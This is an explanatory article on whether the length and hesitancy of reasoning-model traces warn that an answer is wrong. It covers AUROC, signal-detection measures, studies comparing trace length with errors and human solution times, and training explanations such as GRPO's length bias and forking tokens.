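# Visible reasoning traces as cues that an AI answer is wrong

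## Reasoning traces and how to test whether they warn of errors

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning before its final answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and other AI companies followed. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Models write all their text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short, common word is usually one token, while a long, rare word is usually several. Trace length is the number of tokens in the trace.

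Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, describe two ways to make a reasoning model. Developers can train a model with reinforcement learning on large collections of mathematical and scientific problems, or fine-tune it on traces from another model that has already had that training. Either way, the trace is there mainly because it helps the model reach right answers, and any value it has as a warning of wrong ones is a by-product.

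Here is an invented example. A user asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15, and the model writes this before answering:

> From 9:40 to 13:40 is 4 hours. The train arrives 25 minutes before that, so 3 hours 25 minutes. Wait, 4 hours minus 25 minutes is 3 hours 35 minutes. Check: 9:40 plus 3 hours 35 minutes is 13:15. Good.

The final answer, 3 hours 35 minutes, is right, but the trace is about twice as long as necessary and contains a slip and a "wait". A reader might conclude that the model had difficulty and the answer should be checked, or that the model corrected its own mistake and the answer is more likely to be right. Both readings are reasonable, and finding out which is better requires many answers from the same model, some right and some wrong.

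Anyone can redo the subtraction, so nobody needs the trace here. It is harder to judge an answer to a chemistry problem or a point of law when the user has no practical way to check it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, start from this situation, where the answer comes with no guarantee of correctness and the user must decide whether to believe it using whatever else is on the screen. They point out that people who can solve the problem themselves may ignore the accompanying text. The trace matters most to users who can follow it but couldn't work out the answer alone.

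A reader can use a trace in two ways. One is to read it as an argument and look for the faulty step. The other is to suspect an error when the trace runs long or keeps backtracking, without following the argument. Palod and colleagues warn against taking traces as faithful accounts of what the model computed, as do Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. That warning seems to count against the first use more than the second, because length could correlate with error even if no sentence in the trace described the model's actual computation.

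Wrong answers tend to come with longer and more hesitant traces. The question is whether this helps people who see the traces catch more wrong answers, or whether they only trust the system more.

### From the model to the reader

Egon Brunswik's lens model is a standard way in psychology to describe how people infer something they cannot observe, such as another person's intelligence, from cues such as vocabulary or speed of reply. The inference can go wrong because the cues are poor or because the person uses good cues badly.

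Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, apply this to AI systems. Their list of possible cues includes the time a system takes to produce an output and the explanation that comes with it. On their account, an accurate judgement requires a cue that is relevant, meaning that it correlates with the property being judged, and available to the person, who must then detect it and give it the right weight.

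For reasoning traces it is convenient to merge the last two, which leaves three links:

- **Cue validity.** Some visible feature of the trace, such as its length, has to differ between wrong answers and right ones.
- **Display.** That difference has to survive on the way to the screen. Many products show a thought summary, a shortened rewrite of the trace, and a rewrite can remove exactly the feature that carried the signal.
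- **Cue use.** People have to notice the difference and let it move their judgement in the right direction.

Any one of these links can fail on its own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which applies the lens model to people who oversee AI systems, mentions badly designed interfaces, too little viewing time, and gaps in attention, motivation and training as reasons people miss a visible cue. People may also notice that a trace is long but mistake its length for thoroughness, in which case a valid cue of error makes their judgements worse.

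The opposite failure is relying on a cue that has no validity. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls these "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues". Schlicker and colleagues give human-likeness as an example: a designer can make any system seem human, regardless of its capabilities, and people may trust it more as a result. The mere presence of step-by-step text could work in the same way. If every answer comes with a page of orderly reasoning, the presence of that page can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but it may raise their confidence in all of them.

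Cue validity and cue use therefore need separate studies. Validity depends on the model and the set of questions, so a researcher can measure it without recruiting participants. To measure cue use, a researcher has to observe how people's judgements change when a feature of the trace changes. This could be done even with traces that contain no information about whether the answer is wrong.

### Measuring cue validity: AUROC

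Suppose a model answers seven questions, four correctly and three incorrectly. The traces for the correct answers are 400, 600, 900 and 1,500 tokens long, and those for the incorrect answers are 800, 1,800 and 2,500. The traces for incorrect answers tend to be longer, but the two groups overlap, so length is an imperfect warning of error.

AUROC puts a number on this. It is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. With so few answers one can simply count the pairs:

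| Trace length of the wrong answer | Right answers with a shorter trace | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400, 600 | 2 of 4 |
| 1,800 | 400, 600, 900, 1,500 | 4 of 4 |
| 2,500 | 400, 600, 900, 1,500 | 4 of 4 |

Ten of the twelve pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. A value clearly below 0.5 would mean that wrong answers tend to have shorter traces.

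Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *area under roc curve* also explains the measure by pairing, in this case patients who have heart disease with patients who don't. The measure's full name is "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers flagged by mistake. The area under the curve equals the result of the pair count.

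Devic and colleagues prefer AUROC for judging such signals, partly because it depends only on rank. If the 2,500-token trace had been 25,000 tokens long, the AUROC would still be 0.83. This suits trace length, which is not a probability. They also contrast AUROC with calibration error, a common measure of whether stated confidence matches average accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 70% has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical confidence scores don't help a user choose which answers to doubt.

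AUROC doesn't measure how likely an answer with a long trace is to be wrong. In the example, three traces exceed 1,000 tokens, and two of those belong to wrong answers, so a long trace looks like a serious warning. Now suppose a much better model gets 940 of 1,000 questions right, with trace lengths for right and wrong answers distributed as before. A quarter of the right answers (235) and two thirds of the wrong ones (40) have long traces. Only 40 of the 275 long traces, about one in seven, now belong to wrong answers, although the AUROC is unchanged. A user who rejected every answer with a long trace would mostly reject right answers.

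### Measuring what people do: acceptance and d'

In the basic experiment with human participants, people see right and wrong AI answers and say which ones they believe. Two rates describe the outcome: correct acceptance, the share of right answers that a person judges to be right, and false acceptance, the share of wrong answers that a person judges to be right. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with underreliance, the rejection of accurate advice.

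Neither rate means much alone, because somebody who believes everything accepts every right answer and somebody who believes nothing never accepts an error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the perception of faint signals, separates how readily a person accepts answers from how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a model in which each item produces an inner impression, here of how believable the answer seems, and the person says yes when the impression exceeds a threshold. Right answers produce stronger impressions on average, but the two distributions overlap. With a lower threshold, the person accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. Accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones requires reducing the overlap.

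Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two distributions in units of their standard deviation:

d' = z(correct acceptance) − z(false acceptance)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Another measure, c, describes the person's general tendency to accept answers. It is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed, so a negative c means that the person leans towards accepting.

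These formulas let a display raise trust without raising d'. The numbers below are invented:

| Display | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | d' | Judgements correct if 50% of answers are right | Judgements correct if 90% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 60% | 60% |
| Persuasive trace | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | 58.5% | 75.7% |
| Informative trace | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 69% | 69% |

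With the persuasive trace, people accept far more right answers but also far more wrong ones, and their d' doesn't change. Looking only at right answers would make this trace seem successful. With the informative trace, d' nearly doubles, although acceptance of right answers rises less than half as much as with the persuasive trace.

In the last column, where the model is right nine times in ten, the persuasive trace produces the highest percentage of correct judgements, because believing an accurate model is usually correct. This measure can therefore favour credulity, and researchers who use a very accurate model may hardly notice. A shift towards acceptance is also not always a mistake. Berger and colleagues use a model of advice-taking to show that accepting more advice improves the final decision when the AI is more accurate than the person. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI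 Is Allowed* (2026) similarly defines over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. That definition is narrower than the one used here, which counts any acceptance of a wrong answer.

In the same work, a corrected error is a hit, while Berger and colleagues count accepted good advice as a hit. This choice reverses the sign of c but does not change d'.

If a participant in a small study sees four right answers and accepts all four, the acceptance rate is 1 and z is infinite. A common repair adds half a case to the number accepted and one to the number shown, giving 4.5/5, or 0.9, but with so few items the result depends heavily on the repair. Also, d' is independent of the tendency to accept only if both distributions are normal and equally wide. Graded ratings can test this assumption, but Stanislaw and Todorov note that simple yes-or-no judgements cannot.

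We can use d' to follow a cue through all three links. Suppose 75% of a model's wrong answers and 35% of its right ones have long traces, and a user has no other information about which answers are right. A user who accepts an answer only when its trace is short will accept 65% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, for a d' of 1.06. If the user checks the trace on only half of the answers and accepts all the others, the rates become 82.5% and 62.5%, and d' falls to 0.62. If the product rewrites every trace to the same length, d' is 0. If the user takes long traces as a sign of careful work and accepts only answers that have them, d' is −1.06, which is worse than if the user had never seen the traces.

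### Trust ratings, acceptance and discrimination

In some studies of how people respond to AI explanations, participants rate how much they trust the system or how helpful they found the text. Others record whether participants accept the answer. A study can assess discrimination, measured by d', only if it compares how often participants accept right and wrong answers.

Schlicker and colleagues distinguish trust, which they treat as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, from trusting behaviour. They expect the two to be related but not to match exactly. A person who trusts a system may still do the work alone when a mistake would have serious consequences, and a person in a hurry may accept an answer without trusting it much. Lim and colleagues also treat preference as separate, since people may like a format that does not help them find errors.

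Measures with similar names can differ. Palod and colleagues report misjudgment, which is their term for false acceptance as defined above, and false trust, which is the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. The persuasive trace in the table has a false acceptance of 63% regardless of the model's accuracy, but its false trust falls from 44% when half of the answers are right to 8% when nine in ten are.

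## Wrong answers come with longer traces

Reasoning models usually write more when they get a question wrong than when they get one right. Researchers noticed this soon after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose full traces anyone could read. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) grouped the model's attempts at AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems for American high-school students, by trace length and plotted the accuracy of each group. It also describes some long failures. In one, the model took a wrong approach and never abandoned it. In another, it found the right answer to a long multiplication but failed to confirm it, despite a lot of unnecessary checking. Around the same time, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that models tended to report higher confidence after shorter reasoning.

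In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, three newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 1,000 questions three times from each of four benchmarks, which cover general academic subjects, olympiad mathematics, trivia, and graduate-level science and other specialist fields. The researchers left out responses that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer. On all four benchmarks, the median wrong response was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one.

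The lengths of right and wrong responses still overlap substantially, and length alone has an AUROC of about 0.69 on these data. The ratios also pool three models, of which Magistral got about 65% of the questions right and the other two nearly 80%. If one model is both wordier and less accurate than the others, part of the ratio reflects differences between the models. Someone who uses a single model could see a smaller or larger gap.

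### Hard problems and bad attempts

Problem difficulty is a more serious complication, because hard problems take more steps and models get them wrong more often. Wrong answers would therefore have longer traces on average even if right and wrong attempts at any one problem were equally long.

Suppose three models each try an easy problem five times and a hard problem five times, getting the easy one right four times and the hard one right once. The table gives trace lengths in tokens. For simplicity, all of a model's traces for the same problem and outcome have the same length.

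| Model | Easy, right (4 attempts) | Easy, wrong (1) | Hard, right (1) | Hard, wrong (4) | Average of all right | Average of all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 600 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,080 | 2,520 |
| B | 1,080 | 2,520 | 1,080 | 2,520 | 1,080 | 2,520 |
| C | 600 | 300 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,080 | 1,260 |

Models A and B have identical averages for different reasons. Model A writes more on the hard problem whether or not it succeeds, while model B writes more when it fails, whichever problem it has. Ratios like those of Braun and colleagues, which compare all wrong responses with all right ones, cannot distinguish between the two. Model C's failed attempts at each problem are half as long as its successful ones, yet its wrong answers are slightly longer on average because most of them come from the hard problem.

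A length gap that comes only from difficulty is still useful to a user. With model A, an answer after 3,000 tokens is right one time in five and an answer after 600 tokens is right four times in five, so a long trace is a good reason to check. But it adds nothing for a user who already knows that the problem is hard, such as a chemist who asks only hard questions and would see 3,000 tokens every time. If a user runs one question five times and wants to pick the best answer, trace length doesn't help with model A. Answers with shorter traces are more likely to be right with model B, and answers with longer traces are more likely to be right with model C.

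### Trace length and human solution times

Models write more on problems that people find hard. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared trace lengths with the time people needed for the same problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the main figures. The correlation averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Across the seven types it was 0.97, but that figure comes from only seven averages, which lie far apart. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding type for both people and models, and puzzles with coloured grids were the most demanding.

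Hu and Wang repeated the test with two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on six types of problem. The correlations within a type ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the correlation across types was about 0.89. They also cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned on another model's traces followed human times less closely than the models that supplied the traces, with an average correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.64. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 writes somewhat longer traces on everyday reasoning questions that more people get wrong.

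In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object to reading much into such correlations. When they made gpt-oss-120b write longer traces, shorter ones or none, accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, which take people longer. They suggest that models reproduce a pattern in their training data, where harder problems come with longer worked solutions. Hu and Wang found a different result for arithmetic, with the harder version of a sum drawing the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons.

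A long trace can warn users that a problem is hard even if the model writes more only out of habit and the extra tokens don't help solve it. Whether they help matters more on unfamiliar problems, where a learned habit may not apply. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested this with small models trained from scratch. Trace length followed problem complexity on problems like those in training, but the link disappeared on problems with a different structure. It is unclear how far this applies to large commercial models, which are trained on a much wider range of problems. Still, users with unusual questions have less reason to trust trace length as a cue.

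### Several attempts at the same problem

To compare right and wrong attempts at equal difficulty, researchers can have one model answer the same question many times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this early on in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, with 100 attempts per question in mathematics, science and programming. They excluded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, calculated the difference in average length between right and wrong attempts at each remaining question, and averaged the results. Reasoning models' wrong attempts were longer, and the gap was widest on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics sets. Most models without reasoning training showed little difference.

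The same team looked more closely at a collection of mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They sorted the attempts at each problem into five groups by length. On problems of the highest level, the shorter attempts were clearly more accurate. So even when a problem is known to be hard, length can give some indication of whether a particular attempt is wrong.

*ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) is mainly about training models to write less, but an appendix measures how much longer wrong responses are. The experiment used two small models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on output from DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 150 mathematics problems ten times. On the problems that a model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, wrong responses were longer than correct ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the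 larger. These differences are large compared with the larger model's averages in the paper's main tests, which were about 11,400 tokens per AIME problem and about 5,000 per problem on an easier set.

Some of this gap may come from responses that ran on until they became incoherent. The main tests capped responses at 16,000 tokens, and the paper includes an example from the smaller model that breaks down near that limit into strings of "Wait" and stray words. If such responses are counted as wrong, they raise the average length of wrong answers, and they are also the easiest for a reader to recognise. Braun and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding responses that hit the limit, but they did not compare right and wrong attempts at the same question.

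Neither of these repeated-attempt studies applies to questions that a model gets wrong every time, because there is no right attempt for comparison. Those questions may be the ones where a user most needs a warning. A user also normally sees only one trace, without the other nine or 99 that would show whether 9,000 tokens is long or short for that question.

### People often fail quickly

People have long experience of judging one another's work by the effort that went into it. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), Han-yu Wang of the University of Hong Kong suggests that this experience could be a poor guide to reasoning models. (Junlin Wang and colleagues ran the study with 100 attempts per question.) The paper reanalyses the data that de Varda and colleagues released, together with the human data behind them, to compare how long successful and failed attempts last.

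It covers three tasks. In H-ARC, people and models see coloured grids that illustrate a transformation and must apply it to a new grid. In INTUIT, they make physical and social inferences from short stories. In Cortes, they make yes-or-no judgements about relations, such as "A exceeds B, B exceeds C, so A exceeds C". The human data range from 1,536 attempts on INTUIT to 20,052 on Cortes. The model data come from six open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the two gpt-oss models. Wang left out arithmetic because the models made no mistakes on it.

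Wang first computes Cohen's d, the difference in average duration between wrong and right attempts, in units of their standard deviation. Duration is measured in seconds for people and tokens for models, both on a logarithmic scale. On H-ARC, d was between 1.47 and 3.13 for the four models with enough data, so their wrong answers came with much longer traces. For people, d was −0.10, almost no difference.

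These figures still mix hard problems with bad attempts. The four models got only 5% to 20% of the puzzles right, and those were probably among the easiest. Wang therefore fits a regression with item fixed effects:

log t = α + β·c + β_M·(c × M) + δ + γ_item + ε

t is the duration of an attempt, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The term δ accounts for the different scales of seconds and tokens, and ε is the leftover variation. The item fixed effects γ give each problem its own baseline, so a problem that slows everybody down doesn't count as evidence that wrong attempts take longer. The coefficient β is the difference in duration between people's right and wrong attempts at the same problem, and β_M is how much that difference changes for models.

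On H-ARC, β_M was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Wang also ran the regression separately for models and people. The last two columns below show those results converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Task | d for models | d for people | Wrong attempts at the same problem, models | Wrong attempts at the same problem, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 1.47 to 3.13 | −0.10 | 31% longer | 21% shorter |
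| INTUIT | 0.59 to 1.42 | 0.07 | 39% longer | 10% shorter |
| Cortes | 0.82 to 1.96 | −0.31 | 27% shorter | 34% shorter |

People solving H-ARC puzzles resemble the invented model C. They take longer on harder puzzles and fail more of them, but on any given puzzle, the people who fail tend to finish sooner than those who succeed. These two tendencies nearly cancel out in the overall figure. On INTUIT, the human difference is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

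For models on H-ARC, most of the raw gap in trace length seems to come from problem difficulty. Wrong traces were about 2.2 times as long as right ones before adjusting for difficulty and about 1.3 times as long after. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the regression compares different models on the same puzzle. A model that writes long traces and is often wrong could therefore produce the remaining gap even if its wrong answers don't have longer traces than its right ones. The studies that sampled one model repeatedly are better evidence of whether a model writes more when it is wrong.

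The Cortes data are the exception. When Wang analyses the models separately, their right answers have the longer traces, as people's do. When Wang analyses models and people together on the 58 problems they share, the models' wrong answers have the longer traces. This joint analysis takes each problem's baseline mostly from the human data, which are far more numerous. The Cortes data do not settle whether models produce longer traces when they are right or when they are wrong, because each model made only five to eight errors and the result depends on the choice of baseline.

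Wang's records of people's work on H-ARC help explain why some human failures were short. Among failed attempts, the median number of grid edits was 16 in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. Some people evidently stopped early, while others worked hard and still failed. Adjusting for the number of edits roughly halves the difference between people's right and wrong attempts.

A reader who chose the longer of two traces from a reasoning model would more often pick the wrong answer, at least on tasks like H-ARC and competition mathematics. Readers could make this mistake because the same choice can be reasonable with human work. A teacher comparing a three-line and a three-page solution to a hard problem, without checking the mathematics, might prefer the longer one because the author of the short one may have given up. Wang did not test readers, so this is a prediction about their behavior,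 not a finding. The paper also reports that failed H-ARC traces contain more hedging at equal length, which might alert a reader who looks beyond length.

### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

Models sometimes write short traces on hard problems. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning effort collapsed just where problems became hard. A user who trusted short traces would then accept the answers least likely to be right. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten reasoning models on tasks of graded difficulty. Most wrote more as tasks got harder, but the smallest model wrote less on harder language tasks. All ten also failed a test in which the effort for two combined tasks should have equalled the sum of the efforts for each task alone.

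*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong traces from models counting long lists, along with right traces for lists shorter and longer than the length at which models start to miscount. Right traces for shorter lists were brief counts or bare assertions. Several models wrote the same kind of text when lists were too long for them to count reliably, so the form of the trace did not distinguish successes from failures on lists a few dozen items longer. In 434 of the wrong traces, the number in the answer did not follow from the visible reasoning.

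On at least one task, longer traces came with slightly better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) asked models to identify causes and effects in real documents. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of true relationships a model finds with the share of its proposed relationships that are true. The average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 for the longest quarter. Most other models also showed modest gains, but the correlations were weak (below 0.2) and statistically significant for only two models. Longer traces may help because a long document contains many relationships, and a model that stops early misses some. If so, the same could hold for other tasks that require complete answers.

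Search agents are AI systems that issue a series of queries before they answer. In *How AI agents search*, correct answers came with shorter traces than wrong ones in most combinations of agent and search system, though the differences were generally small.

Closed models are harder to study because researchers often cannot obtain the full trace. Braun and colleagues and Wang both used only open-weight models, so their results may not carry over to the strongest closed models of 2026. Response time is a rough substitute for trace length. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed six systems on multiple-choice questions about oral and facial surgery. Three slower reasoning systems (OpenAI's o3, Gemini-Pro and Copilot-Deep) and the quick Gemini-Flash answered faster when they were right. GPT-4o and Copilot-Quick showed no difference. The median response time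 for o3 was 2.0 seconds for right answers and 2.5 seconds for wrong ones, a difference that a user would hardly notice.

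## How well length predicts an error, and why

Wrong answers can have longer traces on average even if length is a poor guide to whether any single answer is wrong. In a study released in October 2025 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Devic and colleagues measured how good a guide it is. They tested six open-weight reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with reasoning training added, so ordinary Qwen2.5 models serve as a baseline for what that training changes.

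The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of the ten datasets, which cover medicine, science, trivia and general knowledge at levels from school to graduate study. One dataset, Folktexts, gives US census details about a person and asks whether their income is above a threshold. Some errors on Folktexts are unavoidable because two people with the same details can have different incomes.

The researchers compared trace length with stated confidence, which they asked for as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, or as a list of five guesses with a confidence for each. The table gives the average AUROC over the ten datasets for the 0-to-100 version.

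| Model (32 billion parameters) | Stated confidence | Trace length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no reasoning training | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |

Length is not much better than guessing at predicting errors for the ordinary model, but it is nearly as good as stated confidence for the reasoning models. When those models gave their confidence as a phrase, length was the better predictor for all four.

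To combine the two, the researchers rescaled each measure to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset, then added them. The sum did better than either measure alone in 110 of 120 cases (four models, ten datasets and three kinds of request). The gain is modest, between 0.01 and 0.03 in the table. Rescaling also requires a batch of answers from the same model to similar questions, to calculate the mean and standard deviation.

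Length is a practical cue because nobody has to request it. When the three 32-billion-parameter models in that test were asked only for an answer, the average AUROC of length changed by 0.005 or less.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. In the version with numbers, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.56 for Skywork-OR1 on Folktexts to 0.84 for OpenThinker2 on TriviaQA. It was between 0.57 and 0.60 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that these models got right 39% to 46% of the time. In general, length was less informative on datasets where the model made more errors. A cap of 4,096 tokens may have inflated the figures, since answers that reached it would be long and probably wrong.

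### Problem difficulty

Devic and colleagues examined three possible reasons why length predicts errors. The most obvious is problem difficulty. To test this explanation, they gave OpenThinker2 10,000 questions from DeepMath-103k, a set of math problems that another language model had rated for difficulty. They calculated the AUROC separately at each difficulty level.

Correct answers got steadily longer as questions got harder. But within every difficulty level, length predicted errors better than chance, so length gives some information that the difficulty rating doesn't.

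The rating controls only roughly for difficulty. Two questions at the same level can differ in difficulty, and a question that one model rates as easy may be hard for another, as the researchers acknowledge. But the stricter studies, which sampled one model many times on the same question, also link length to error, so difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the signal but not all of it.

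### The length bias in GRPO

Another possible cause is a quirk of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

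GRPO also divides by the number of tokens in the answer, as the full formula in Yi and colleagues shows. If we leave out the terms that prevent large changes, the push on each token is

push per token = A / t

where A is the advantage of the answer and t is its length. Suppose a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

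| Answer | Length in tokens | Advantage | Push per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Right, long | 4,000 | +1 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong, short | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 4,000 | −1 | −0.00025 |

The formula reinforces right answers more strongly per token when they are short, and penalizes wrong answers less per token when they are long. Over many rounds, this could teach a model to write briefly where it tends to succeed and at length where it tends to fail, and length would then predict errors as a side effect.

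A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the bias by dropping the division by length, but length became at least as informative after training with it as after training with GRPO. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics with each method for about 200 steps, then tested it on the same ten datasets. The average AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.538 to 0.643 with GRPO and to 0.683 with Dr. GRPO.

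The bias may still affect the most extreme traces. After GRPO training, wrong answers on TriviaQA had a median length of 836 characters but a mean of 2,846, so a few were extremely long. After Dr. GRPO, the median was 1,093 and the mean 1,314. These extremes barely affect AUROC, but a user would notice them.

This small experiment raised the average AUROC by about 0.03, whereas the four large reasoning models are between 0.09 and 0.14 above ordinary Qwen2.5. It shows that length can become somewhat informative without the division, but the division could still contribute to the larger effect in those models. Skywork-OR1 offers some further evidence. Its developers also removed the division, and its wrong answers on TriviaQA average 4,601 characters, against 2,666 for right ones. However, they started from R1-Distill, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so Skywork-OR1 could have inherited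 the pattern from earlier training. OpenThinker2 and iw-SFT also learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces and could have inherited the pattern too.

### Forking tokens

The explanation that Devic and colleagues favour concerns the points at which a trace could easily have gone another way. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Entropy measures how widely these probabilities spread:

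H = −Σ p log p

If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.06 (with natural logarithms). If two tokens have 50% each, it is 0.69, and with three or more equally likely tokens it is higher. A forking token is one that tends to appear where entropy is high.

For each model and dataset, the researchers listed the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy, leaving out any that appeared in fewer than 20 answers. The overall list for Skywork-OR1 includes "perhaps", "maybe" and "wait", but also less obvious words such as "another", "also" and "what". They then counted how often the listed tokens appeared in each trace.

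This count predicted errors about as well as length did. For OpenThinker2, the average AUROC was 0.738 for the count and 0.728 for length. For Skywork-OR1, it was 0.699 and 0.693. For ordinary Qwen2.5, both were below 0.60. Even a single word could predict errors about as well as length. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the number of times OpenThinker2 wrote "maybe" had an AUROC of 0.786, against 0.787 for length. This slightly overstates how well a single word predicts errors, because the researchers picked the best of the 50 words for each dataset after seeing the results.

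Length may predict errors because, on questions a model is likely to get wrong, several continuations are often about equally likely. The model would then try one, drop it and try another, making the trace longer. When a question is easy for the model, one continuation is usually far more likely than the rest, so the trace goes straight to the answer.

The data fit this explanation but do not establish it. Long texts contain more of almost every word, and on the typical dataset the count of forking tokens correlated with length at well above 0.8. Using the count alongside length to predict errors improved the AUROC by only about 0.01 over length alone. Forking tokens may cause the extra length, or they may accumulate in traces that are long for some other reason.

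### Length without reasoning training

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes the more basic claim that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. The main comparison uses Qwen3, a later Alibaba family with a setting that turns the reasoning trace on or off, so the same model can be tested with and without a trace. Althoubi tested Qwen3 at two sizes, along with two reasoning models from the Olmo-3 family and two models from Google's Gemma-3 family, which the paper describes as having no reasoning training.

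Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times. Three of the five benchmarks, MATH-500, AIME and AMC, are competition mathematics with open-ended answers. The other two are multiple choice, GPQA-Diamond with four options per question and MMLU-Pro with ten. Length here covers the whole output, because a model without a reasoning trace still writes out its working. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,200 tokens with the trace off and 5,251 with it on.

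The table shows how well length predicted errors on MATH-500, and how much lower the AUROC was on the other four benchmarks taken together.

| Model | Reasoning | AUROC of length on MATH-500 | Loss on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.929 | 0.220 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 0.897 | 0.161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.893 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 | 0.111 |
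| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 0.857 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 | 0.111 |

On MATH-500, length predicted errors about equally well with and without reasoning. The average was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it, and a model without reasoning training had the highest value. Althoubi had predicted in writing, before the analysis, that reasoning would strengthen the link between length and errors, and reports that the prediction failed.

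How well length predicted an error depended heavily on the kind of benchmark. Across all eight models, the AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on the three open-ended mathematics sets, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on the two multiple-choice sets. The losses in the last column partly reflect this difference, since two of the other four benchmarks are multiple choice. Althoubi also tested other signals, such as how often repeated answers agree, and length had the largest loss in six of the eight models.

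The study is also relevant to forking tokens. A count of hedging words predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on MATH-500 well, but not after an adjustment for length. The count probably predicted errors because longer traces contain more of these words, rather than because the words themselves indicate an error.

### Why the answer format may matter

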